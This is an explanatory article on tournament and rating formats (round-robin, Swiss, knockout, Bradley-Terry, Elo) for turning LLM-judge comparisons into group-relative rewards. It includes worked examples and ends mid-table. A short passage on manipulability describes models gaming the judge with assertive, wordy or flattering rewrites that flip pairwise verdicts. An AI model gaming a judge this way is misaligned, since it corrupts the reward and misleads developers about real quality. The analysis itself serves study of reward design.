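# Tournament and Rating Designs for Computing Rewards in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

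## Why training needs a ranking of several answers

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model answers a question, the answer is given a numerical score called the reward, and the model is adjusted to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward is easy to compute for a sum or a piece of code because a program can check the result. No such check exists for a travel plan, a research report or a short story, so developers ask a second language model, the judge, to assess the answers.

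Tournament and rating designs are rules for using that judge, which compares several answers to the same question in pairs. The design sets which pairs are compared and how the results become one reward per answer. The formats come from sport and chess, whose organisers have long had to rank many players from few matches. The evidence on whether they suit training is mixed, and it comes from mathematics, simulations, real competitions, tests of judges and training runs.

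### Rewards relative to a group

Most current methods reward an answer only in relation to others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, describe such group-relative methods as the default for reinforcement learning of language models. The best known, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method that it replaced needs an additional network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one. The model writes several candidate answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the expectation. Together these answers form a group, whose size is N. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64; experiments with tournaments mostly use 8 or 16. Each candidate answer then receives an advantage:

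advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. A made-up group of four answers shows the arithmetic, first with rewards far apart and then with rewards close together.

| Candidate answer | Reward, far apart | Reward, close together | Advantage in either case |
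|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.83 | −1.34 |

In the first case the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.224; in the second they are 0.845 and 0.011. The advantages are the same because subtracting the mean removes the general level of the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. If all four answers received the same reward, every advantage would be zero, and the prompt would add nothing to training, however many of the answers were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about reward design in general. GRPO therefore needs a judge to provide the order and relative spacing of answers to one prompt.

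### Marks and matches

A judge can rank a group of answers in two ways. In pointwise scoring, it sees one answer at a time and gives it a score, often using a list of criteria. In pairwise judging, it sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each such comparison is called a match. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of tournament rewards for travel planning and web research, runs every match twice, with the order swapped, and adds up the scores. A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes 56 calls, compared with 8 for pointwise scoring. A group of sixteen contains 120 pairs and takes 240 calls, compared with 16.

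Pointwise scoring takes little compute and puts all prompts on the same scale. If a model averages 0.9 on recipes and 0.4 on legal summaries, its developers learn where it is weak, and a rising average suggests that training is working. Tournament results provide neither kind of information. In *Tournament-GRPO*, a study of knockout-style rewards for long research reports, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that their reward measures an answer only against others from the same model, so its curve over time cannot show whether training has converged. They had to rely on a separate benchmark for that.

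Yet GRPO makes no use of the shared scale across prompts, because it subtracts each group's mean. Judges capture differences between prompts more easily than differences between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a GPT-5 judge mark four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The marks correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's marks was between prompts, and GRPO discards that variation. Always choosing the answer with the highest mark achieved only 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

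### When answers become alike

This problem grows as the model improves, because its answers tend to become similar in quality and receive similar scores. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. They also had the judge score the same answers to an example prompt repeatedly, and its scores for one answer varied about as much as the scores of different answers. One example proves little about how common the problem is, but Landesberg's larger sample offers further evidence. The GPT-5 judge used only about 20 values on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16.1%. According to Yang and colleagues, training itself also contributes, because the model learns to satisfy the easy criteria, such as style, until nearly every answer earns full marks on them, while the use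 of evidence or the depth of insight still varies.

Bunching matters more because the judge is inconsistent. Suppose the judge marks the invented group again and mistakenly lowers A's mark by 0.02 and raises C's by 0.02. When the rewards are far apart, A's advantage falls from 1.34 to 1.30. When they are bunched, A and C change places and A's advantage falls from 1.34 to −0.45, so training makes A, the best answer, less likely.

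*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models such reversals by treating each mark as the true quality plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Subtracting the group mean leaves an error with standard deviation σ√(1 − 1/N), and the advantage has the wrong sign whenever this error opposes and exceeds the answer's true distance from the mean. In a group of eight where the error is as large as the true spread, the sign is wrong about one time in seven for an answer one standard deviation from the mean, and about three times in ten for an answer half as far away. Most answers lie less than one standard deviation from the mean, so for most answers the sign is wrong more often than one time in seven.

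Dividing by the standard deviation makes matters worse. As *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains, the variance of the rewards is roughly the variance of true quality plus the variance of the noise, and the division scales this total to one for every prompt. When a group's answers differ little in true quality, noise makes up more of the scaled variance, yet the group affects the model as strongly as one with clear winners. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a matching lower bound on the error of the update, which, with noisy rewards, is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

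One remedy is to leave out the division, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested this on open-ended tasks with a noisy learned reward. The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 57.0% to 61.2%. On mathematics problems, where the reward was simply right or wrong, the change had little effect, which is consistent with the noise argument. This remedy needs no extra computation, so any tournament should be compared with it. But it only makes the doubtful updates smaller. It doesn't correct the order of answers that the judge has misranked or separate answers with equal marks.

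A judge can tell two answers apart in a direct comparison even when it gives them the same mark. Landesberg had the same judge assess 7,000 pairs both ways, and ties fell from 59.8% with marks to 3.9% with direct comparison. In 3,662 of these pairs, the marks had tied although the reference scores favoured one answer. When comparing those answers directly, the judge picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found a similar advantage when comparing whole systems on MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions. With pointwise marks from a single judge, adding questions could not raise reliability above a limit of 0.600 to 0.798 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), depending on which judges were eligible. With pairwise judging, the limit was 0.986. Ranking systems over many questions is easier than ranking eight answers to one question,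 though, so the 0.986 limit may not carry over to training.

The best reason for caution comes from a smaller test in Landesberg's own data, in which the judge compared all six pairs among four answers. The winner was a worse choice than the answer with the highest mark. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, on 100 prompts, the matches captured 12.3% of the possible gain and the marks 26.2%. With GPT-5, on 40 prompts, they captured 68.6% and 79.8%. The samples are small, and the test involved picking one answer rather than training a model, but it shows that more comparisons don't always produce a better order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points to one way matches go wrong. When the judge had to choose, it still picked a winner in many pairs with nearly equal marks, and the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated. A ranking has a top and a bottom even when the answers are equally good,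 so it too can magnify noise.

### The organiser's problem

If there are too many pairs of answers to compare them all, and some verdicts are wrong, someone has to choose which pairs to compare. Sports organisers face the same choice. In a chess tournament with a hundred players and nine rounds, each player meets only nine of ninety-nine possible opponents, and the final table must still be credible. *Tournament design* (2024), a research review, divides the organiser's choices into the format, the seeding (placing players by their expected strength), the draw, the schedule and the ranking method. All of these have counterparts in training.

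Chess players have records of past games that can be used for seeding, but candidate answers are new at every prompt, so seeding them takes extra judge calls. Many sports events are also held mainly to find a champion, whereas GRPO assigns an advantage to every answer in the group, so a mistake between sixth and seventh place also affects the training update. A format that is good at finding the winner may therefore rank the other answers too poorly for training.

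The designs can be compared on three measures. The simplest is the number of comparisons, which includes both the total number of judge calls and the number of rounds that must run one after another. In a round-robin, where every answer meets every other, all matches can run at the same time, while a knockout cannot start its second round until the first has ended. The total alone may be a poor guide to training time. Yang and colleagues report that, for groups of eight, training took 11.5 hours with pointwise scoring, which used 8 calls per prompt, and 59.7 hours with a single knockout, which used 7. Comparing all 28 pairs took 88.6 hours. The knockout was probably slower partly because of the wait between rounds and partly because a judge prompt containing two research reports is long.

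Ranking accuracy measures how closely the final order matches the true order of quality. A common measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If a ranking of eight answers gets 24 of the 28 pairs right, its tau is (24 − 4)/28, or 0.71. On open-ended tasks nobody knows the true order, so researchers often substitute the order from a full round-robin, which Zhang and colleagues call their gold standard. That order includes the judge's errors, so a format that uses fewer judge calls may match it perfectly and still misjudge quality.

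The last criterion, manipulability, is the extent to which something other than better quality can earn an answer a better placing. It covers two problems. One is gaming the format, which means profiting from the rules of the competition, as when a team loses on purpose to get an easier opponent in the next round. The model cannot do this deliberately, because it writes every answer before any draw takes place, but training strengthens any trait that goes with a good placing, whether or not it was intended. Gao and colleagues prove that when an answer's reward depends on the rest of the group, subtracting the group mean creates a zero-sum contest, in which an answer gains by lowering the rewards of the others as well as by raising its own. They worked mainly with rewards for diversity, where this did serious damage. Their formula implies a milder effect for plain win rates within a group,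 which already sum to a constant. There, the subtraction only enlarges the update by a factor of N/(N − 1), or 8/7 in a group of eight.

A model can game the judge by producing answers with features that impress it but don't make the answers better. Pairwise judging may be more vulnerable to this than scoring each answer separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style. The judge then reversed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared answers directly, and in 9% when it scored them separately. The lower rate may be partly because separate scores bunch together and seldom change for any reason, including flattery. In a companion test with answers of equal quality, the separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases.

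## How round-robin, Swiss and knockout tournaments rank eight answers

In this invented example, eight candidate answers to one prompt are labelled A to H, from best to worst by true quality. The judge's only mistakes are preferring D to B and G to F. The table gives its verdicts on all 28 pairs.

| Answer | Beats | Loses to | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E, F, G, H | none | 7 |
| B | C, E, F, G, H | A, **D** | 5 |
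| C | D, E, F, G, H | A, B | 5 |
| D | **B**, E, F, G, H | A, C | 5 |
| E | F, G, H | A, B, C, D | 3 |
| F | H | A, B, C, D, E, **G** | 1 |
| G | **F**, H | A, B, C, D, E | 2 |
| H | none | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | 0 |

Every format below uses these verdicts, and a repeated match gives the same result, so any difference between the final orders comes from the choice of matches and the method of ranking. Two errors in 28 verdicts is a generous assumption, because an accuracy of 78.5%, which Landesberg's GPT-5 judge reached on pairs with tied marks, would produce about six.

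### Round-robin

In a round-robin, the judge compares all 28 pairs in a single round, and each answer's score is the fraction of its seven matches it wins.

A wins all its matches and finishes first. G finishes above F because the judge mistakenly prefers G to F. The other mistake creates a cycle in which B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. All three lose to A and beat E, F, G and H, so they share second place with five wins each. Their matches against each other don't break the tie, because each has one win and one loss.

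No other tie-break based on the results would separate B, C and D either. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves that a rule which treats all players alike cannot always produce a strict order, because some sets of results are symmetric. Here, renaming B as C, C as D and D as B leaves the table of results unchanged, so only outside information, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order, could separate them. Sports organisers often need a strict order anyway, but in training the tied answers can receive the same reward. Breaking the tie with a coin toss would add noise.

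The round-robin orders 24 of the 28 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and leaves three tied. If ties count as neither right nor wrong, Kendall's tau is (24 − 1)/28, or 0.82.

### Swiss system

A Swiss tournament has a fixed number of rounds and eliminates no answers. Zhang and colleagues' version for language-model answers uses about log₂ N rounds for N answers, which is three rounds for a group of eight. Each round pairs answers that have the same record so far. The example also follows the chess rule against rematches. When several pairings are allowed, one is chosen at random.

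| Round | Matches, winner first | Wins after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B, C–H, D–G, E–F | 1: A, C, D, E; 0: B, F, G, H |
| 2 | A–C, D–E, B–H, G–F | 2: A, D; 1: B, C, E, G; 0: F, H |
| 3 | A–D, B–E, C–G, F–H | 3: A; 2: B, C, D; 1: E, F, G; 0: H |

After twelve matches, three answers have two wins and three have one. The usual tiebreak is the Buchholz score, the sum of the wins of an answer's opponents, on the reasoning that wins against strong opponents are worth more than wins against weak ones. D met G, E and A, which won 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 matches in total. B met A, H and E, and C met H, A and G, for a score of 4 each. D therefore takes second place, and B and C share third. Among the answers with one win, E and G have Buchholz scores of 5 and F has 2.

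The final order is A, D, B and C (tied), E and G (tied), F, H, with a tau of 0.71. The mistake about D and B did not affect this order because they were never paired. D finished above B and C because they had each played H, which won no matches.

Even a perfect judge would not have guaranteed the right order. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (Csató and Sziklai, 2026) cites an earlier result that, without upsets, three Swiss rounds with eight players always get the first and last places right but not the middle ones. If every round pairs players with equal records, one player finishes with three wins, three with two, three with one and one with none. The second-best player ties with two others on two wins, so its place depends on the tie-break.

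The draw also affects the ranking. In round three, B, C, E and G had equal records and had not played each other, so B–C and E–G would have been equally valid pairings. B and E would then have won, leaving E with two wins and C with one. C would have dropped from joint third to joint fifth, and tau would have fallen to 0.64.

### Knockout

A single knockout needs the fewest matches, seven in three rounds. With the same opening draw as the Swiss example, A beats B, C beats H, D beats G and E beats F. In the semi-finals A beats C and D beats E, and A beats D in the final. A ranks first and D second, C and E tie for third, and B, F, G and H tie for fifth. Tau is only 0.46.

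None of the seven matches was an upset, but B, the second-best answer, landed in the bottom tier because it met A in the first round. Such early meetings are a general weakness of random brackets. In a bracket of eight, B is equally likely to occupy any of the seven places not taken by A, and three of those are in A's half. So B meets A before the final with probability 3/7 (1/7 in the first round and 2/7 in the semi-final). For N answers the probability is (N/2 − 1)/(N − 1), which rises to 7/15 for sixteen answers and approaches one half as N grows.

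Even with a perfect judge, the draw can also misplace answers further down. The fourth-best has a 3/7 chance of meeting one of the three better answers in the first round, and losing that match puts it in the bottom tier with the worst answers. In one draw out of 35, B, C and D all land in A's half, so the fifth-best answer finishes second.

A knockout also leaves ties. Four answers lose in the first round and two in the semi-finals, so seven of the 28 pairs have no order. Unless the ties are broken, tau can be at most 0.75, even with the best draw. Zhang and colleagues break them using scores. Their judge scores both answers in each match as well as picking a winner, and answers eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores. In an unseeded knockout, though, each of the four first-round losers has a score from only one match, and B was scored alongside the best answer in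 the group.

### Seeded knockout

Seeding is the usual way to keep strong players from meeting too early. *Tournament design* gives the standard bracket for eight players, in which seed 1 meets seed 8 and seed 4 meets seed 5 in one half, and seed 2 meets seed 7 and seed 3 meets seed 6 in the other. The top two seeds can therefore meet only in the final.

Zhang and colleagues obtain the seeds from a preliminary stage. The model writes one of the eight answers by always choosing the most likely next word, and the judge compares each of the other seven with this reference answer. The judge's scores determine the order of the seven, because wins and losses alone would only separate the answers better than the reference from those worse than it. The reference answer is ranked by its average score over the seven matches.

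Suppose E is the reference answer and the scores give the order A, C, B, D, E, G, F, H, which swaps B with C and F with G. In the first round, A plays H, D plays E, C plays F and B plays G. The earlier letter wins each match, so A beats D and B beats C in the semi-finals, and A beats B in the final. The resulting ranking is A, B, then C and D tied, then the other four tied, which gives the maximum tau of 0.75. If the seeding scores also break the ties, only F and G remain in the wrong order and tau rises to 0.93.

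Confusing B and C did no harm because seeds 2 and 3 are in the same half of the bracket. Other seeding errors are more harmful. If the scores had put D second and C fourth, B would have met D in the semi-final and lost because of the judge's mistake.

Seeding also doubles the number of matches, from seven to fourteen. *Merging Knockout and Round-Robin Tournaments* (Gokcesu and Gokcesu, 2022) raises a more basic objection, that a very good estimate of everyone's strength may make a tournament unnecessary. For language-model answers, a tournament can still be useful because the preliminary scores, which take little compute, are rough. All seven come from comparisons with a single answer, and two answers that both clearly beat it may be hard to tell apart until they are compared directly.

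### Double elimination

Double elimination uses a similar number of extra matches to give answers a second chance. An answer that loses in the main bracket moves to a losers' bracket and leaves the tournament only after a second defeat. Zhang and colleagues use a random draw for this format to keep the number of matches close to that of the seeded knockout.

With the same opening draw, B, F, G and H lose and move to the losers' bracket. There B beats H and G beats F, which eliminates H and F. In the main bracket, A beats C and D beats E, so C and E move down. In the losers' bracket, C then beats G, B beats E, and B beats C. A beats D in the main final, so D moves down to play B. D beats B because of the judge's mistake, then loses to A again in the grand final.

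The ranking is A, D, B, C, then E and G tied, then F and H tied. B moved up from the bottom tier to third place, and would have been second without the upset. Tau is 0.71, the same as for the Swiss tournament. The grand final brought the total to fourteen matches. If D had won the final, A would have had only one defeat, and the standard rules would have required a rematch.

### Matches and rounds

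| Format | Matches | Sequential rounds | Final order in the example | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 28 | 1 | A, B=C=D, E, G, F, H | 0.82 |
| Swiss | 12 | 3 | A, D, B=C, E=G, F, H | 0.71 |
| Single knockout | 7 | 3 | A, D, C=E, B=F=G=H | 0.46 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 4 | A, B, C=D, E=F=G=H | 0.75 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 6 | A, D, B, C, E=G, F=H | 0.71 |

A single example cannot show which format is best, and this one has an unlucky draw that pairs A with B in the first round. It does show that the formats distribute matches differently. In the Swiss tournament, every answer plays three different opponents. In the single knockout, A plays three matches and B only one, so the results give the most information about the answers that finish at the top, although training needs a reward for all eight.

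The costs diverge as the group grows. Each entry gives the number of matches, with the number of sequential rounds in brackets.

| Format | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin, N(N − 1)/2 | 28 (1) | 120 (1) | 2,016 (1) |
| Swiss, (N/2) log₂ N | 12 (3) | 32 (4) | 192 (6) |
| Single knockout, N − 1 | 7 (3) | 15 (4) | 63 (6) |
| Seeded knockout, 2N − 2 | 14 (4) | 30 (5) | 126 (7) |
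| Double elimination, 2N − 2 | 14 (6) | 30 (8) | 126 (12) |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. A rematch in the grand final adds one match and one round to double elimination.

At the group sizes common in training, Swiss and knockout tournaments save fewer judge calls than their reputation in sport suggests. A Swiss tournament plays 43% of all possible pairs in a group of eight, but under 10% in a group of 64. It needs slightly fewer calls than a seeded knockout for eight answers and slightly more for sixteen. A round-robin needs the most calls, but it can finish first if there is enough hardware to run the judge in parallel.

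Gokcesu and Gokcesu propose a design between these formats that removes players at a steady rate instead of halving the field. The first player in a provisional order meets the last, the second meets the second-last, and so on. After each round, every run of neighbouring losers changes places with the run of winners just below it, and the lowest-ranked losers leave. With eight answers and four rounds, the field shrinks from eight to six, four and two, for ten matches in all. The design works best with a good provisional order, though a random one is allowed. Players who leave can continue in a separate league to produce a full ranking.

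### How chess pairs its players

The Swiss system gets its name from Julius Müller, a Swiss teacher whose format was first used at a chess tournament in Zürich in 1895. Modern chess rules are much more detailed than the version tested on language models. The International Chess Federation's *Basic Rules for Swiss Systems* (2025), in force since February 2026, require the organiser to announce the number of rounds beforehand, forbid two players from meeting twice, and generally pair players with the same score. If the number of players is odd, one sits out each round and normally receives the points for a win.

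Several pairing systems satisfy these rules. The most common in major events is the Dutch system, according to *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments* (2021). Players with equal scores form a group, ordered by their rating before the event, and the top half plays the bottom half. In a group of eight, the first plays the fifth, the second plays the sixth, and so on. If that breaks a rule, the software tries other arrangements in a fixed sequence. Players without a suitable opponent move down to the next group. FIDE (2025) lists 21 criteria in order of priority, many of which concern who plays White and who has recently moved between groups.

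Swiss tournaments in chess use ratings to keep the favourites apart in the first round, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Swiss tournament of language-model answers starts without any estimate of strength. If the example's eight answers had been seeded in their true order and paired by the Dutch system, ignoring colours, twelve matches would have ranked A first, C and D tied for second, then B, E, F, G and H. This ranking has a tau of 0.82, the same as the round-robin's. Perfect seeding is unrealistic, but the comparison shows that results for the Swiss system in chess don't necessarily carry over to a version with a random start.

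Chess tournaments also handle bias differently. White has an advantage because it moves first, so the chess rules balance colours over the tournament. In general, nobody plays the same colour three times in a row, and the numbers of games a player has with white and with black differ by at most two. A judge that favours the answer in one position creates the same problem, which Zhang and colleagues solve by running each match twice, once in each order. Balancing positions across rounds instead, as in chess, would halve the number of calls, but each verdict would still be biased, and three rounds leave little chance for the bias to even out.

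Avoiding rematches also takes care. FIDE requires each group's pairing to leave a legal pairing for everyone not yet paired. *SABER-Math* (2026), which used a Swiss tournament and a language-model judge to rank 150 documents, took a simpler approach. It works upwards from the lowest score and gives each document the closest available opponent it has not met, which can leave some documents unmatched in later rounds. With eight answers and three rounds, a full pairing within equal records always exists, but a poor choice of pairs can rule it out. If F had beaten G in round two of the example, B, C, E and F would have had one win each. Pairing B with C would then have left E and F, who had already met, so they would have had to play A and D.

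### Tie-breaks and their critics

Ties are also common in chess, and FIDE's *Play-Off and Tie-Break Regulations* (2024) list many ways to break them. The organiser chooses several and applies them in order until one separates the players. If they all fail, the players draw lots, unless the tournament allows shared places. FIDE added more options in March 2026, partly to make drawing lots rarer.

The choice matters in the example, where A has three wins and B, C and D have two each:

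| Tie-break | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz: sum of all opponents' wins | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Buchholz Cut-1: the same, without the weakest opponent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sonneborn-Berger: sum of the wins of beaten opponents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Progressive score: sum of an answer's running totals | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Cut-1, which FIDE describes as the most used modification, removes D's advantage. The progressive score is the only one of the four that separates B from C, and it wrongly puts C ahead because C beat H in round one while B lost to A. The other three must leave B and C level, because swapping B with C and E with G leaves the list of twelve results unchanged. This is another case of the symmetry that Feys describes. Only the order of play can separate B from C, and that order depended on luck.

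*On the ranking of a Swiss system chess team tournament* (Csató, 2017) criticises the official method more broadly. Players with weaker results face weaker opponents, so a player who starts badly and recovers has probably had an easier schedule than one who starts well and ends with the same points. Buchholz can correct for this only when points are exactly equal, so a player with even slightly more points ranks higher regardless of the strength of opponents. In the alternative draw for round three, E finished above C by two wins to one, although C had lost only to A and B and had a Buchholz score of 5 to E's 4.

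Csató's repair is to calculate wins and strength of opponents together. In the least squares method, when everyone has played the same number of matches, each player's rating satisfies

rating = (wins − losses) ÷ matches + average rating of the opponents

Each opponent's rating depends on the ratings of that opponent's own opponents, so the method solves for all the ratings at once. A related method, the generalized row sum, has a parameter that sets how much opponents' strength counts. At zero, the method ranks by wins alone, and as the parameter grows, it approaches least squares. Rating systems such as Elo and the Bradley-Terry model also account for the strength of opponents.

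For the alternative draw, least squares gives E a rating of 0.25 and C a rating of −0.25. E's results contribute +0.33 and its opponents −0.08, while C's results contribute −0.33 and its opponents +0.08. Correcting for opponents narrows the gap between them from 0.67 to 0.50 but leaves E ahead. Least squares also produces the same order as wins and Buchholz in the original draw, with the same ties. Three matches per answer provide too little information for a better formula to recover the true order.

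Large tournaments leave more to correct. Csató (2015), in *Ranking by pairwise comparisons for Swiss-system tournaments*, examined the 2010 Chess Olympiad, where 149 teams played eleven rounds and only 7.3% of the possible pairs met. He converted each match result into a ratio of strengths and found the strengths that best fitted all the ratios. The official table had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the teams' ratings before the event, and his tables had correlations of 0.965 to 0.969. This is only modest evidence for the correction, since earlier ratings are an imperfect guide to how well a team played at the event. A full round-robin, where every pair meets, needs no correction. Csató shows that least squares and the generalized row sum both give the same order as points in that case.

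## How rating systems estimate strength from incomplete results

As the Swiss and knockout examples showed, win counts can mislead when competitors have met different opponents. At the 2011 European Team Chess Championship, 38 teams played nine Swiss rounds, which covered 171 of the 703 possible pairs. France started well, met strong teams as a result, and finished 19th. Csató (2016), in *A Pairwise Comparison Approach to Ranking in Chess Team Championships*, estimated all the teams' strengths jointly, and France came tenth or higher in every version of the calculation. Georgia, which had faced much weaker opponents, fell from 13th to 23rd or lower. Nobody knows the true order, but Csató's main version correlated at 0.92 with the teams' pre-event ratings, compared with 0.87 for the official table.

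### The Bradley-Terry model

The best-known model for this kind of correction is the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo devised it for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each competitor has a positive strength, and

chance that X beats Y = strength of X ÷ (strength of X + strength of Y)

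A competitor with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 in 75% of matches. Only the ratio matters, so doubling every strength changes nothing. In terms of log-strengths (the natural logarithms of the strengths), the chance depends only on a difference:

chance that X beats Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(y − x)), where x and y are the log-strengths

The model can compare competitors that have never met. If X beats Y in three matches out of four, and Y beats Z in three out of four, then X's odds of beating Y and Y's odds of beating Z are both 3 to 1. Multiplying them gives X 9-to-1 odds of beating Z, or a 90% chance.

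The likelihood of a set of strengths is the probability they give to the results that actually occurred. For independent matches, it is the product of the winners' chances. Fitting the model means finding the strengths with the highest likelihood. At that point, each competitor's expected number of wins in the matches it played equals its actual number, as Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Zermelo's method starts from any positive strengths and repeats one calculation until they stop changing:

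new strength of X = wins of X ÷ sum, over X's matches, of 1 ÷ (strength of X + strength of opponent)

Stronger opponents make the sum smaller, which raises X's strength. The formula includes every opponent X met, whether or not X beat them, unlike the Sonneborn-Berger tie-break.

Hamilton and colleagues explain the correction as a count of "effective matches". Suppose a competitor would win half its matches against the whole field, but has played four matches with a 25% chance of winning each. Those four count as two effective matches, so one win gives a corrected win rate of one half instead of one quarter.

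Zermelo's method can be slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) rearranges the formula, which cut the average number of iterations from about 1,270 to 12 in simulations with 1,000 players and 50,000 matches. The faster version should update the strengths one at a time. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) shows that it may never converge if it updates them all at once. For eight answers, either method takes negligible time compared with a single judge call.

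The model also has extensions that suit language-model judges. The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side. Butler and Whelan describe a version for taste tests, where people may prefer whatever they try first. It multiplies the first item's strength by an extra factor, which is estimated together with the strengths. The same factor could represent a judge's bias towards the first answer in the prompt. One group contains too few matches to estimate the factor well, but developers could pool many groups if the bias is similar across prompts.

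### Unbeaten answers and penalties

The fit fails if one answer is unbeaten. Raising its estimated strength always makes its wins more likely, so the best estimate is infinite. For the same reason, the estimated strength of an answer that loses every match falls to zero. A finite fit exists only if, for every way of splitting the answers into two groups, each group contains an answer that has beaten an answer in the other group.

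Tournaments among a few answers rarely meet this condition. A knockout always leaves its winner unbeaten. A Swiss tournament with log₂ N rounds also leaves one answer unbeaten if every match has a winner and pairs answers with equal records. Even in the round-robin example, A won all seven matches and H lost all seven.

Butler and Whelan show that if a chain of wins leads from one competitor to another but not back, the fitted chance that the first beats the second is 100%. If no chain connects them in either direction, any chance fits the results equally well. In the knockout, B played only one match, a loss to A, so B could rank anywhere below A.

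The usual fix is a penalty that pulls all strengths towards the average. Newman gives each competitor one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. This is equivalent to assuming, before any match, that each competitor's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use a penalty on the squares of the log-strengths in the training method *Reasoning Arena*. Both methods always give finite strength estimates.

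With Newman's imaginary matches, the seven knockout results produce the order A, D, C, E, B, G, H, F. Kendall's tau rises from 0.46 to 0.57 without any extra judge calls. The four first-round losers rank by the strength of the answer that beat them, which puts B ahead of the other three. This improvement comes from the penalty, because the results alone place B only relative to A. It depends on assuming that an answer is about average until the results indicate otherwise.

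### Why a full round-robin needs no ratings

If every competitor has met every other once, Bradley-Terry ranks them by number of wins. *Ranking Participants in Tournaments by means of Rating Functions* attributes this result to Stob, who proved it in 1985 for a broad class of methods based on Zermelo's.

The proof is short. At the fit, a competitor's wins equal the sum of its chances against all the others. Now add an imaginary match of each competitor against itself, with a chance of one half. For a competitor with log-strength x, this gives

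wins + ½ = sum, over all competitors including itself, of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(y − x)), where y is each one's log-strength

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of x for everyone, so more wins mean a higher strength and equal wins mean equal strength. Both penalties preserve this order because they only add another term that is also the same increasing function of x for everyone. The proof holds even if the model describes the judge poorly.

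Fitting the model to all 28 verdicts in the example therefore cannot separate B, C and D, or correct the mistake about F and G, but it does change the spacing between answers. With Newman's penalty, the log-strengths are 2.14 for A, 0.79 for B, C and D, −0.26 for E, −0.80 for G, −1.41 for F and −2.19 for H. A has two more wins than B, C and D, which each have two more than E, but the first gap in log-strength is about 1.4 and the second about 1.0. A weaker penalty would stretch the ends further, and with no penalty A's strength would be infinite. The distance between the best answer and the rest therefore depends partly on the penalty the developer chooses.

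### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo's system, introduced for chess in the early 1960s, updates the ratings after every match:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The actual score is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change. Suppose a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1700, with K = 20. The winner's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × 0.76, about 15 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. If the favourite had won, each rating would have changed by only about 5 points.

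Elo's expected score is the Bradley-Terry chance of winning, with strengths put on a scale where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 and one unit of log-strength is about 174 points. When a player with a chance p of winning wins, raising that player's log-strength slightly increases the log-likelihood of the result at a rate of 1 − p. This rate is the gap between the actual and expected score, which Elo uses to update ratings, so each update is a small step in the direction that makes the latest result more likely. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, identify this as online gradient descent, a standard method for learning from data that arrive one item at a time. A full Bradley-Terry fit goes over all the matches repeatedly until the strengths settle, whereas Elo uses each match once.

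The result therefore depends on the order of the matches. The table shows Elo ratings for the twelve matches of the original Swiss example, calculated first in the order played and then from the last round to the first. Both calculations use K = 32 and start all ratings at 1500. The final column gives the Bradley-Terry fit with Newman's penalty, converted to the Elo scale.

| Answer | Wins | Elo, rounds 1 to 3 | Elo, rounds 3 to 1 | Bradley-Terry |
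|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1548 | 1548 | 1795 |
| D | 2 | 1516 | 1516 | 1604 |
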